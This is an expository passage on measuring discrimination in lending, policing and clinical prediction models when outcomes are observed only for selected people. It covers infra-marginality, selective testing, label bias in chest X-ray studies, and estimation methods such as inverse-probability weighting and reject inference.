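Researchers can avoid the problem of infra-marginality by estimating the cut-offs themselves. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) does this for police searches of drivers, where a lower cut-off is harsher because a search is a burden.

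Average search and success rates can't establish which group faces the harsher rule. In one invented example, officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Officers could produce these figures by searching red drivers with at least a 30% chance of carrying contraband and blue drivers with at least a 35% chance. They could also produce them if the cut-off for blue drivers were 25% and blue drivers' risks were more spread out. In the second case blue drivers face the harsher rule, but both the search rates and the success rates suggest bias against red drivers. More records of the same kind would not help distinguish the two cases.

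Simoiu and colleagues' "threshold test" therefore assumes that each group's risks follow a beta distribution, a standard curve that can be bell-like or skewed, and that race and police department each shift that curve separately. These assumptions let the test use differences between departments to estimate the cut-offs. The researchers applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

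| Drivers | Share searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The success rates for white and black drivers differ by only 3 points, but the estimated cut-off for black drivers is less than half that for white drivers. In Raleigh, searches of black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which suggests bias against white drivers under the outcome test. But the estimated cut-offs were 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, so if the model is right, the bias was against black drivers.

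Simoiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to be certain which test is right about Raleigh. The model reproduces the observed search and success rates well, but the invented example shows that quite different cut-offs can also reproduce such rates. The method also needs many decision-makers to compare, so it would not work for a bank with a single automated policy.

### Finding borrowers at the margin

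Lenders and regulators can instead look for real applicants near the cut-off, most obviously in a middle band of credit scores. This works only if a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group.

Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues tested this in *Credit Access in the United States* (2026), using credit records linked to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, 61% of black people fell at least 90 days behind on a payment in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. The 14-point gap between black and white people violates sufficiency. If a lender used the same score cut-off for everyone, black borrowers just above it would probably default more often than white borrowers just above it.

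These figures cover missed payments on any account, including phone and utility bills, so they are not default rates on a new loan. They also describe a much broader population than approved borrowers, since about 91% of Americans have a credit file by age 30. Average scores in 2020 were 719 for white people and 621 for black people, a gap of 98 points. Bakker and colleagues cite studies of mortgage data that found gaps of only 10 to 60 points, and a study by Blattner and Nelson that found no evidence of miscalibration among mortgage applicants. Differences in method may explain part of the contrast, but mortgage applicants are also a selected group with better credit than most people.

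Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, found the same problem with scores in mortgage data. Black applicants defaulted more often than white applicants at every credit score, and a machine-learning model with many more variables also underestimated black applicants' risk. The researchers therefore looked for people who had sent nearly identical applications to several lenders and received one approval and one refusal.

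The application records don't identify individuals, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to match applications. Nobody can take out two first mortgages on the same property, so if a matched pair of approvals led to two loans, the pair must have come from two people. The researchers used this to check the matches, and they estimate that more than 92% of their clusters each represent a single applicant.

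Among all 39.3 million loans in Elzayn and colleagues' matched data, 8.3% of black borrowers and 2.3% of white borrowers missed at least three payments within two years. Marginal black borrowers also defaulted more often than marginal white borrowers, so the gap did not change direction in the narrower group as it did in the invented example. Taken at face value, this means lenders applied a slightly lower standard to black applicants. The researchers suggest that lenders may instead underestimate black applicants' risk, as the researchers' own model did, or may consider more than default risk.

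A metric closer to equal opportunity gives a different impression of the same kind of applicant. Among people who applied to several lenders, got a mortgage and did not default, black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely than white applicants to have had every application approved.

One approval and one refusal show only that an applicant fell between two lenders' standards, which may be far apart. People who apply several times may also differ from those who give up after one refusal. The sample also shrinks quickly. When Elzayn and colleagues compared states, only 29 had at least five black applicants who had applied more than once, got a loan and defaulted.

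Small samples would also make it hard for the invented lender to measure the gap precisely. With 100 borrowers near the cut-off in each group, the 4-point gap would have a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. Reducing that margin to 4 points would take about 640 such borrowers in each group. Only a fifth of the advantaged group's borrowers are near the cut-off, so the lender would need about 3,200 approved borrowers from that group.

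*What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* defines racial bias as a departure from accurate statistical discrimination. On this definition, a marginal test can show that a lender isn't ranking people by any accurate prediction of the outcome, even one that uses race. Even a precise result needs careful interpretation, because a lender that broke the law by using race to make accurate predictions would still pass the test.

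### When loans have different prices

The comparison so far treats approval as the lender's only decision, but many lenders also charge riskier borrowers more. An auditor can then learn little from a group's default rate about whether the lender treated that group well, because the lender may have charged enough to cover the risk. Higher payments can also cause some defaults.

However, risk-based pricing can avoid the problem of infra-marginality. If a lender wants an expected profit of 5% on every one-year loan and loses everything when a borrower defaults, it would charge 7% interest to a borrower with a 0.98 probability of repaying and 28% to one with a 0.82 probability. Both loans have the same expected profit, so a group's average profit no longer depends on its mix of safe and risky borrowers. If one group's loans are more profitable, the lender is probably overcharging that group.

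Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025), in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, applied this idea to 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online lending platform made in 2019. Loans to black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. By this measure, the platform gave black borrowers and men relatively favourable terms.

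The test assumes that lenders want the same return from everyone, but this platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. That difference doesn't explain the result, because the platform's average target returns for black borrowers and men were among the highest. Coots and colleagues also considered whether these borrowers were better at shopping around, so that only their cheapest loans appeared in the data. Using later applications, they estimated what the returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, and the differences between groups remained.

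The more likely cause is a failure of sufficiency. At the same interest rate, black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women slightly less often than men. The platform did not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same information, without race or gender. Their model underestimated black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's. They cite *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), by Corbett-Davies and co-authors, to support the point that such errors are unsurprising in a model that ignores group membership.

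Adding race and gender to the model corrected the errors, but American law forbids lenders to do this. Coots and colleagues estimate that satisfying sufficiency this way would cut black applicants' approval rate by about 3 percentage points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 percentage points.

The platform could not legally ask applicants their race, so the study estimated it from names and locations. This may have affected the results, since Bakker and colleagues found that a credit-scoring company had missed racial differences in calibration mainly because it inferred race from postcodes.

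The profit test also covers only people who received loans. Coots and colleagues point out that a lender could refuse a random share of minority applicants and offer fair terms to the rest, and a comparison of profits would not detect the discrimination.

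## Clinical data: tested patients, eligible patients and comparisons within a group

A hospital doesn't know whether the patients it never tested were sick, just as a lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The hospital's problem is easier to overlook because untested patients still have medical records, and researchers often treat a patient with no recorded diagnosis as healthy. An audit can then seem to cover the full population even though its results depend on which patients doctors tested.

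### Missed cases that nobody tests

Suppose each group has 100 patients with a disease, and a model flags 70 of them in each group, so the true positive rates are equal. Doctors test every flagged patient and some of the patients the model missed, but they test more of these missed patients in the advantaged group.

| Patients with the disease | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
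| Flagged and tested | 70 | 70 | |
| Missed by the model but tested | 15 | 5 | |
| Missed by the model and never tested | 15 | 25 | |
| True positive rate, all patients | 70 of 100 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 0 points |
| True positive rate, tested patients | 70 of 85 (82%) | 70 of 75 (93%) | −11 points |

Among tested patients, the model seems to perform 11 points better for the disadvantaged group, but only because doctors overlooked more of that group's sick patients, so fewer of the model's mistakes were detected.

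Counting untested patients as healthy doesn't change the true positive rates, which are still 82% and 93%. These rates cover only people with a recorded disease, so they leave out untested patients who have the disease, whether those patients are counted as healthy or excluded from the data.

Less testing is not enough by itself to create the false gap. Suppose the records date from before the hospital had the model, and doctors tested 40% of the disadvantaged group's sick patients, whether or not the model would have flagged them. The data would then include 28 of the 70 flagged cases and 12 of the 30 missed ones, and the measured rate would be the correct 70%. What matters is how much more often doctors test flagged patients than missed ones. If a sick patient is t times as likely to be tested when flagged, the odds formula from the registry example gives a measured rate of

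TPR × t / (TPR × t + 1 − TPR)

In the table, t is 2 for the advantaged group and 6 for the disadvantaged group.

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 patients and a model that found 75% of the positive cases. The measured rate fell to 63% when patients near the model's threshold were the most likely to have a recorded outcome, and rose to 85% when patients far from it were. If a hospital tested mostly patients near the threshold in one group and mostly patients far from it in the other, an audit could therefore find a 22-percentage-point gap in a model that works equally well for both.

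Using a model can also cause this problem. Corbin and colleagues trained three models to identify laboratory tests with predictable results, so that doctors could skip them, and then simulated doctors following the models' advice. The patients who still had tests were those whose results the models predicted with the least confidence, and the measured AUC was up to 20% too low. If such a model spared one group more tests than another, its measured performance could be worse for the group that had benefited more.

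### Dropping untested patients or counting them as healthy

How the auditor treats untested patients does matter for sufficiency. Suppose each group has 100 patients with a score of 0.2, of whom 20 are sick. Doctors test all 100 in the advantaged group but only 40 in the disadvantaged group, including 16 of the 20 who are sick.

| Treatment of untested patients | Disease rate, advantaged group | Disease rate, disadvantaged group | What the audit suggests about the disadvantaged group |
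|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 20% | 20% | The score is accurate |
| Left out | 20% | 16 of 40 (40%) | The score is far too low |
| Counted as healthy | 20% | 16 of 100 (16%) | The score is too high |

Leaving out the untested patients means assuming that they are sick as often as the tested ones, 40% of the time. Counting them as healthy means assuming that none of them is sick, when 4 of the 60 are, or 7%. The resulting figure of 16% covers every patient with that score, so an auditor could present it as a whole-population result, but it is still wrong because it counts those four sick patients as healthy.

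The two errors lead to opposite decisions. A hospital would raise the disadvantaged group's scores if it believed the 40% and lower them if it believed the 16%. Lowering them could lead doctors to test even fewer of the group's patients and miss more cases.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, warned of this feedback loop. They use "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups, and "undertesting" for such a difference among patients with the same risk. They also explain that researchers count untested patients as healthy because a model trained only on tested patients may be valid only for the small share of people who get tested. Sometimes the definition of the disease requires counting untested patients as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, note that some definitions of sepsis,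 a life-threatening reaction to infection, rely on blood cultures, so by those definitions a patient who never had one does not have sepsis.

Chang and colleagues worked out when a model trained on such records will rank one group's patients less accurately than another's. They considered three situations:

- The groups have the same mix of features, and the same features carry the same risk. No gap arises, however unequal the testing, because the model can't tell the groups apart.
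- The groups have different mixes of features. A gap arises if doctors undertest the group at higher risk and miss cases as a result. Undertesting the group at lower risk does little harm, and in a simulation it never produced an AUC gap above 0.01.
- The same features carry different risks in the two groups. A gap can arise unless, within each group, sick patients at higher risk are always less likely to go untested.

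The proofs for the second and third situations assume that the features perfectly separate sick from healthy patients. All three results also come from comparing the model's predictions with the true diagnoses, which are known in a simulation but not in a hospital. The first result gives an auditor little reassurance, because a model that serves both groups equally can still show an 11-point gap among tested patients.

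Researchers who want to test a remedy on hospital data face the same difficulty. Chang and Wiens treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses of 5,301 patients as the truth and hid some of them with a simulated testing rule. But those diagnoses came from a definition that already counts untested patients as healthy.

### How unequal testing is in practice

Chang and colleagues compared 337,630 hospital admissions of white patients with 80,293 of black patients in MIMIC-IV, a set of records from a Boston hospital. Black patients were less likely to have several common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. This difference does not prove undertesting, because the two groups may have needed different care.

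*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) matched each black patient's emergency visit with a visit by a white patient of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency). The matched sample had 94,320 visits at the Boston hospital and 141,510 at a hospital in Michigan.

| Test | Boston: white rate minus black rate | Michigan: white rate minus black rate |
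|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | +1.7 points | +2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | +1.5 points | +1.9 points |
| Blood culture | +0.9 points | +0.7 points |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage) | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

White patients had most of these tests slightly more often, but black patients had more troponin tests. An auditor therefore can't assume that a disadvantaged group is undertested for every disease. Nurses may assign triage scores differently by race, but the results were similar when the researchers matched patients without using the scores.

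These differences are much smaller than the one in the invented example. In Boston, black patients had blood cultures about 8% less often than matched white patients. If doctors in the example had tested the disadvantaged group's missed cases 8% less often than the advantaged group's, the false gap there would have been about 1 point instead of 11. However, the hospital figures are averages over all visits, and most of those patients probably did not have the disease. Testing could be much less equal among the sick patients whom a model misses, who determine the size of the false gap.

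### When testing reverses a model's ranking

Selective testing can affect more than error rates. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG) to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries, but they reserve this test for patients they already suspect have the condition.

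Some forms of the disease show up on an ECG and others may not. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG, and 50 of them have a form that the ECG can't show. Doctors choose whom to catheterise from symptoms and blood tests, and they catheterise 40 of those 50 but only 60 of the other 950. Another 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG, and 250 of them have the disease. Doctors catheterise 800 of these 1,000 without regard to who has the disease.

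| Share with the disease | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Catheterised patients | 40 of 100 (40%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |
| Other patients | 10 of 900 (1%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

A model trained on the catheterised patients would learn that a normal ECG is more worrying than an abnormal one. That is correct for those patients, who had other warning signs, but badly wrong for everyone else.

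Schubert and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They trained three models on emergency visits that led to catheterisation to predict which patients would then receive a stent or bypass surgery. Among catheterised patients, the models' AUCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.77. They then applied the models to 65,854 visits in which doctors ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress test, and checked who had a major cardiac event within 30 days. On these visits, the AUCs ranged from 0.38 to 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

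The outcome had to differ between the two groups of patients, because nobody can know which untested patients needed a stent. That might explain some of the drop, but other models, trained to detect types of heart attack, had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 on the same untested patients and outcome. A model trained to detect unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.31.

The study compares tested patients with untested ones, not one protected group with another. But if doctors test one group less, more of its members will be among the patients whom such a model ranks backwards, and an audit of catheterised patients would not detect this.

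### The chest X-ray dispute

The best-known argument about group gaps in medical AI concerns chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on 707,626 images from three public collections. Each image is labeled with the diseases it shows from a list, or "no finding" if it shows none of them. The study's underdiagnosis rate is how often the model labels an image "no finding" when it shows a disease. If Y = 1 means disease, this rate is one minus the true positive rate, so unequal rates across groups violate equal opportunity.

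| Collection | Images | Sex with the higher underdiagnosis rate | Age group with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston hospital) | 371,858 | Female | 0–20 |
| CheXpert (Stanford Hospital) | 223,648 | Female | 20–40 |
| ChestX-ray14 (National Institutes of Health) | 112,120 | Male | Over 80 |
| All three combined | 707,626 | Female | 0–20 |

Only MIMIC-CXR records race and insurance. In that collection, the models also underdiagnosed black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) more often than others. The underdiagnosis rate was even higher for some combinations of patient characteristics. For example, it was higher for Hispanic women than for white women.

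The groups with more missed diseases generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are biased towards labelling these patients healthy, since a model that was less accurate for them would make more errors of both kinds. They also calculated what share of the patients labelled healthy were really sick. This share, a measure closer to sufficiency, tended to be lower for women than for men and for younger people than for older people. They attribute the contrast with the missed-disease results to differences in how common disease is in each group.

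Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, object that the experiment can't separate a biased model from biased data. One reason they give is that base rates differ between groups. In CheXpert, 9% of black women over 40 have the label "no finding", compared with 21% of those under 40. They argue that with differences this large, a single threshold will produce unequal error rates even if every label is right.

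Suppose 10% of diseased lungs and 80% of healthy lungs look clear on an X-ray, at any age. Using the CheXpert percentages, 1,000 older women would include 163 with clear-looking images, of whom 72 (44%) are healthy. 1,000 younger women would include 247, of whom 168 (68%) are healthy. Now suppose a model can estimate age from the image and reports "no finding" when a patient is more likely healthy than not. It would report "no finding" for the younger women with clear-looking images but not for the older ones. Its underdiagnosis rate would be 10% for younger women and zero for older women, even though the labels are correct and the images are equally informative for both groups.

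Models may be able to do something similar with race. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) cites evidence that an algorithm can almost completely separate chest X-rays by patients' self-reported race.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They wrote in the 2021 paper that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease is less common in one group, because the model's mistakes still put members of that group at a disadvantage. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the harm to patients could be the same whatever causes the gap, but point out that the remedy depends on the cause. If different base rates explain the gap, developers can adjust thresholds or reweight the training data. If doctors systematically missed disease in one group, the labels are wrong, and the best remedy is for experts to relabel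 the images.

Wrong labels also make the audit unreliable. The researchers split each collection at random, so the test labels have the same kinds of errors as the training labels. Suppose doctors recorded 20 of 100 sick patients in one group as healthy. A model that copied the doctors would miss the same 20 but seem to make no mistakes, while a model that found all 100 would seem to raise 20 false alarms.

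In this example, doctors' missed diagnoses hide underdiagnosis by the model, just as missing tests did. They would tend to make an audit understate the gap, so they are a poor explanation for the high rates that the study measured. Errors in the other direction could inflate the rates, because a healthy patient mislabelled as sick counts as underdiagnosed when the model correctly finds them healthy. Such errors are plausible because software produced the labels from radiologists' written reports, and Bernhardt and colleagues cite a check against radiologists in which the software's F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76.

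Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and *Nature Medicine* printed a reply to both critiques. Later research has found similar gaps without settling their cause. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a newer kind of model that learns from images and text together, using the MIMIC X-rays. The model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. This supports the finding that models make unequal errors on these labels, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the labels or the base rates.

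Researchers can study the effect of wrong labels by deliberately introducing errors. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* did this with breast density in mammograms, and found that the harm depends on the affected group's size and on how easily a model can distinguish that group from others. The experiment assumed that the original labels were correct. The X-ray dispute is about whether that assumption is safe, and settling it would require independent diagnoses of a large sample of the patients.

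### Ranking patients within a group

An audit can also leave out comparisons between people whose outcomes are known. A separate AUC for each group compares people only with others in that group, as in the earlier lending example with women and men. Hospitals usually apply one threshold to everyone, so the ranking across groups affects who gets treatment.

Wang and colleagues measured the difference for PREVENT, an American Heart Association equation that estimates a person's 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Of the 166,088 Americans in their test data, 1.8% had a recorded event caused by clogged arteries during an average follow-up of about seven years.

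The researchers used AUC and the concordance index, a similar measure that takes timing into account. The concordance index is the share of pairs in which the person who had the event sooner also had the higher predicted risk. The within-group version compares members of a group only with each other. The group-level version, which they propose, uses every pair with at least one member of the group.

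| Group | Concordance, within group | Concordance, group level | AUC, within group | AUC, group level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |

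PREVENT ranks patients about equally well within each racial group. At the group level, its results for Asian patients differ from those for black and white patients by about 0.07 to 0.08 on both measures. The concordance gap between people with private and public insurance is also larger at the group level (0.186) than within groups (0.104).

But the two group-level measures give opposite results for some groups. Asian and Hispanic patients have the highest concordance and the lowest AUC, while people with public insurance have the lowest concordance and the highest AUC in the table. Wang and colleagues describe the AUC results as a "related but not identical pattern" and do not explain the reversal. The reversal is surprising because the within-group figures nearly agree, and because events were so rare that both measures mostly compare someone who had an event with someone who didn't.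 Differences in how long each group was followed might partly explain it. The figures are good evidence that within-group comparisons can miss something, but they don't establish which groups PREVENT ranks badly.

A high group-level figure can also hide a problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people in the advantaged group and 10 of 1,000 in the disadvantaged group have a heart attack.

| Person with a heart attack | Person without one | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
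|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group | Disadvantaged group | 9,900 | 78% |
| Disadvantaged group | Advantaged group | 9,000 | 60% |
| Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | 99,000 | 90% |
| All pairs involving the disadvantaged group | | 117,900 | 87% |

The disadvantaged group's overall figure is 87%, which looks better than the 78% within the group. But when its members who go on to have a heart attack compete for treatment with healthy people from the advantaged group, the model ranks them correctly only 60% of the time. The overall figure hides this because it does not distinguish which member of a pair had the heart attack, and in 84% of the pairs it was someone in the other group. An auditor concerned with equal opportunity should also report the second row separately, as Kallus and Zhou's cross-group AUC does.

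### Whole cohorts and clinical subsets

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, reviewed 41 studies and counted 62 fairness metrics, but found little clinical validation of them. Calculating one metric on both a whole cohort and a clinical subset of it, such as one age band, one ward or the patients who meet an eligibility rule, can be more informative than adding more metrics. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, for example, calculated underdiagnosis rates by sex, race and insurance across MIMIC-CXR and among patients aged 0–20. Among groups defined by two traits, the rates were highest for patients aged 0–20 who were female, black or on Medicaid, which suggests that the overall gaps persist within that age band.

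*FAIRMETRICS* (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) describes software that calculates fairness metrics with confidence intervals. In its example, a model predicts which intensive-care patients with respiratory failure will die within 28 days. The model flagged 62% of the women who died and 38% of the men who died, a difference of 24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 39). The positive predictive values were 62% for women and 66% for men, with no clear difference. The example also includes a condition restricting patients to those over 60, but the printed results cover only the whole test set. That condition applies only to a comparison of how often the model flags each sex, so it would not give the gap in true positive rates among older patients.

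Such a figure could change the interpretation. Suppose the model flagged 70% of deaths among patients over 60 and 20% of deaths among younger patients, with no difference between the sexes at either age. If 84% of the women who died were over 60, but only 36% of the men who died were, the model would flag 62% of deaths among women and 38% among men, which matches the published gap. That gap would fit equally well with a model that misses more men at every age. A doctor who treats only older patients would need to know which explanation is true.

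The same comparison is useful for medical care itself. Chang and colleagues report some rates at the Boston hospital both for all emergency visits and for the matched ones:

| Boston emergency visits | White patients | Black patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count, all visits | 69.6% | 60.5% | 9.1 points |
| Complete blood count, matched visits | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 points |
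| Admitted to hospital, all visits | 51% | 36% | 15 points |
| Admitted to hospital, matched visits | 37.7% | 35.0% | 2.7 points |

Most of each difference disappears among matched visits. White patients were older, with a median age of 55 compared with 46, and nurses rated their cases as more urgent on average. The matched figures are therefore better evidence of whether staff treat similar patients differently. The figures for all visits show how much more often white patients' records contain a blood count, and a model trained on all visits learns from that larger difference.

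The researchers also split the matched visits by whether the hospital admitted the patient, and some of the testing differences narrowed again. They warn against taking this as a sign of less bias, because admission also differed by race. If staff are slower to admit black patients, those admitted may be sicker than admitted white patients, and similar testing rates could then hide undertesting of black patients.

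The X-ray study also uses subsets of this kind. MIMIC-CXR has race and insurance data only for patients who were at some point admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 X-rays lack them. The gaps by race therefore describe people who became seriously ill, while the gaps by age and sex cover a broader population. The National Institutes of Health hospital, where men had the higher underdiagnosis rate, admits only patients with an illness that its researchers are studying. This selection may explain why the sex gap reversed there, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also note that the hospital's dataset has only frontal images, covers a different set of diseases and was labelled with different software.

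An auditor who doesn't know which subsets matter can search for them. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) proposes an algorithm that repeatedly splits patients wherever predicted and observed risks diverge most, and stops when the remaining differences could be due to chance. Neher and Wolfson applied it to six models that predict death after a heart attack and found that performance consistently varied with age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. An audit by sex alone would have missed some of this variation.

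Neher and Wolfson also point out that recorded outcomes can be misleading if treatment has changed them. Suppose 100 patients in each group have an accurate score of 0.2 for the risk of dying without treatment, and a treatment cuts that risk by 90%. If half of the advantaged group's patients receive it and none of the disadvantaged group's do, 11% of the first group and 20% of the second will die. Sufficiency then appears to fail by 9 percentage points, even though every outcome is recorded and the score was accurate for both groups, because the disparity is in who received the treatment.

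## Estimating the whole-population gap from partial data

In the funded-loans example, an audit of past borrowers shows the disadvantaged group 5 points ahead when it is actually 20 points behind. To find the true gap, the lender needs to know how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can estimate this from similar applicants it funded, work out the range of possible answers, or lend to some people it would normally refuse.

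So far the example has counted only creditworthy applicants, whom the lender can't identify in advance. Suppose its full records look like this, where a high score is one that the new model would approve:

| | Advantaged, high score | Advantaged, low score | Disadvantaged, high score | Disadvantaged, low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 75 | 200 | 50 | 300 |
| Funded under the old policy | 75 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
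| Funded and repaid | 60 | 20 | 40 | 10 |

In both groups, 80% of funded borrowers with high scores repaid their loans, and 20% of those with low scores did.

### Weighting the funded borrowers

Inverse-probability weighting counts each funded borrower as several people, to make up for similar applicants whom the lender refused. The lender first uses all its applications to estimate each person's chance of funding, π, given their group and recorded features. The estimated true positive rate for group a is then

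(sum of D/π) / (sum of 1/π)

where both sums cover the group's funded borrowers who repaid, and D is 1 if the new model would approve them.

The old policy funded everyone with a high score, so those borrowers have a weight of 1. It funded half of the advantaged group's low scorers and a sixth of the disadvantaged group's, so their weights are 2 and 6. The estimates are

- Advantaged group: 60 / (60 + 20 × 2) = 0.60
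- Disadvantaged group: 40 / (40 + 10 × 6) = 0.40

This recovers the true gap of 20 points.

The method needs two assumptions, which Coston and colleagues call selection on observables and positivity. Selection on observables means that lending decisions depended only on recorded features, so among applicants with the same record, those who would repay were no more likely to get a loan than those who would default. Positivity means that every applicant had some chance of getting a loan.

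Suppose selection on observables fails because loan officers met the disadvantaged group's low scorers and could partly tell who would repay. They still funded 50 of the 300, but these included 20 of the 60 who would repay, instead of 10. The weight is still 6, because the lender calculates it from all low scorers, so the estimated rate falls to 40 / (40 + 20 × 6), or 25%. The lender would report a gap of 35 points, which is further from the true 20 than the 8 points it would have reported without weights.

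A strict cut-off violates positivity. The first bank used to lend to everyone who scored 0.3 or more and to nobody else, so all its past borrowers would have a weight of 1. Weighting would leave its measured gap at 0.1 points when the true gap is 15 points, because no borrower in its records can represent the people who scored below 0.3.

A small chance of funding is also a problem, because dividing by it gives a few people very large weights. In the example, the disadvantaged group's estimate depends heavily on 10 borrowers. If the old policy picked low scorers at random, it could easily have funded as few as 4 or as many as 16 of the 60 who would repay. The estimated rate would have been 63% with 4 and 29% with 16.

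### Predicting the missing outcomes

Lenders use the term "reject inference" for methods that include refused applicants in the calculation, often by predicting whether they would have repaid. Coston and colleagues describe two versions. Both start by fitting a model on funded borrowers to predict the outcome from recorded features.

- Reject inference by extrapolation keeps the recorded outcomes of funded borrowers and uses predictions for everyone else.
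- Interpolation and extrapolation uses predictions for everyone, so a funded borrower's yes-or-no outcome becomes an estimated probability.

The true positive rate is then the expected number of repayers whom the new model approves, divided by the expected number of repayers. In the example, the first method counts 10 recorded repayers among the disadvantaged group's low scorers and adds 20% of the 250 who were refused, for a total of 60. The second takes 20% of all 300, which is also 60. Both methods give an estimated rate of 40 of 100.

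Both versions need the same two assumptions as weighting. When positivity fails, they still produce an estimate, but that estimate depends on how the outcome model extrapolates. The first bank's records show repayment rates only for scores of 0.3 and above. A straight line through those rates would correctly predict that people who score 0.1 repay 10% of the time. A random forest, which averages the outcomes of similar past cases, would predict the 30% rate seen at 0.3 for everyone who scores lower.

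| Outcome model | Advantaged group's estimated rate | Disadvantaged group's estimated rate | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| Random forest | 76% | 39% | 37 points |

The two models fit the past borrowers equally well, so the bank couldn't use its own records to choose between them. The random forest's error distorts the disadvantaged group's estimate more because 680 of that group's 1,000 applicants scored below 0.3, compared with 270 in the advantaged group.

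Coston and colleagues' theoretical guarantee assumes that the lender knows the true outcome rate for every set of features, and they note that estimation errors will weaken the guarantee. In their Commonwealth Bank simulation, models trained with predicted outcomes had higher AUCs than every model trained on funded applicants alone, and smaller disparities than all but one of them. This is evidence that the predictions help train a fairer model. It doesn't show how accurately the predictions would measure a gap, because the researchers evaluated the models with simulated outcomes for everyone rather than the predictions.

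Both methods also need the features of people whose outcomes are missing. In their second application, Coston and colleagues used COMPAS data that included neither features nor outcomes for defendants who remained in jail, so they did not correct for the exclusion of these defendants.

An auditor can combine weighting with outcome modelling in a doubly robust estimator. If μ is a person's predicted probability of repaying, the estimated number of repayers is the sum, over all applicants, of

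μ + (S / π) × (Y − μ)

The second term is zero for people without a recorded outcome. For everyone else, it uses the prediction error to correct the total. Suppose the outcome model predicts that 10% of the disadvantaged group's low scorers would repay, or 30 people instead of 60. It would predict 5 repayers among the 50 the lender funded, when there were 10. Multiplying this shortfall of 5 by the weight of 6 adds the missing 30 people.

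If the outcome model is right, its errors average zero, so wrong weights do little harm. This means only one of the two models has to be right. But the estimator still relies on selection on observables and positivity, so it would not correct for the loan officers' hidden information or the first bank's strict cut-off. Coston and colleagues mention that their framework allows such estimates but don't test them.

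### Adding unlabelled data from the full population

Selection often depends on the outcome as well as the features, which violates the assumption of selection on observables. De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues, in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, propose a method that allows some selection of this kind. It needs a labelled sample, which may be badly skewed, and an unlabelled sample that represents the full population and records each person's group.

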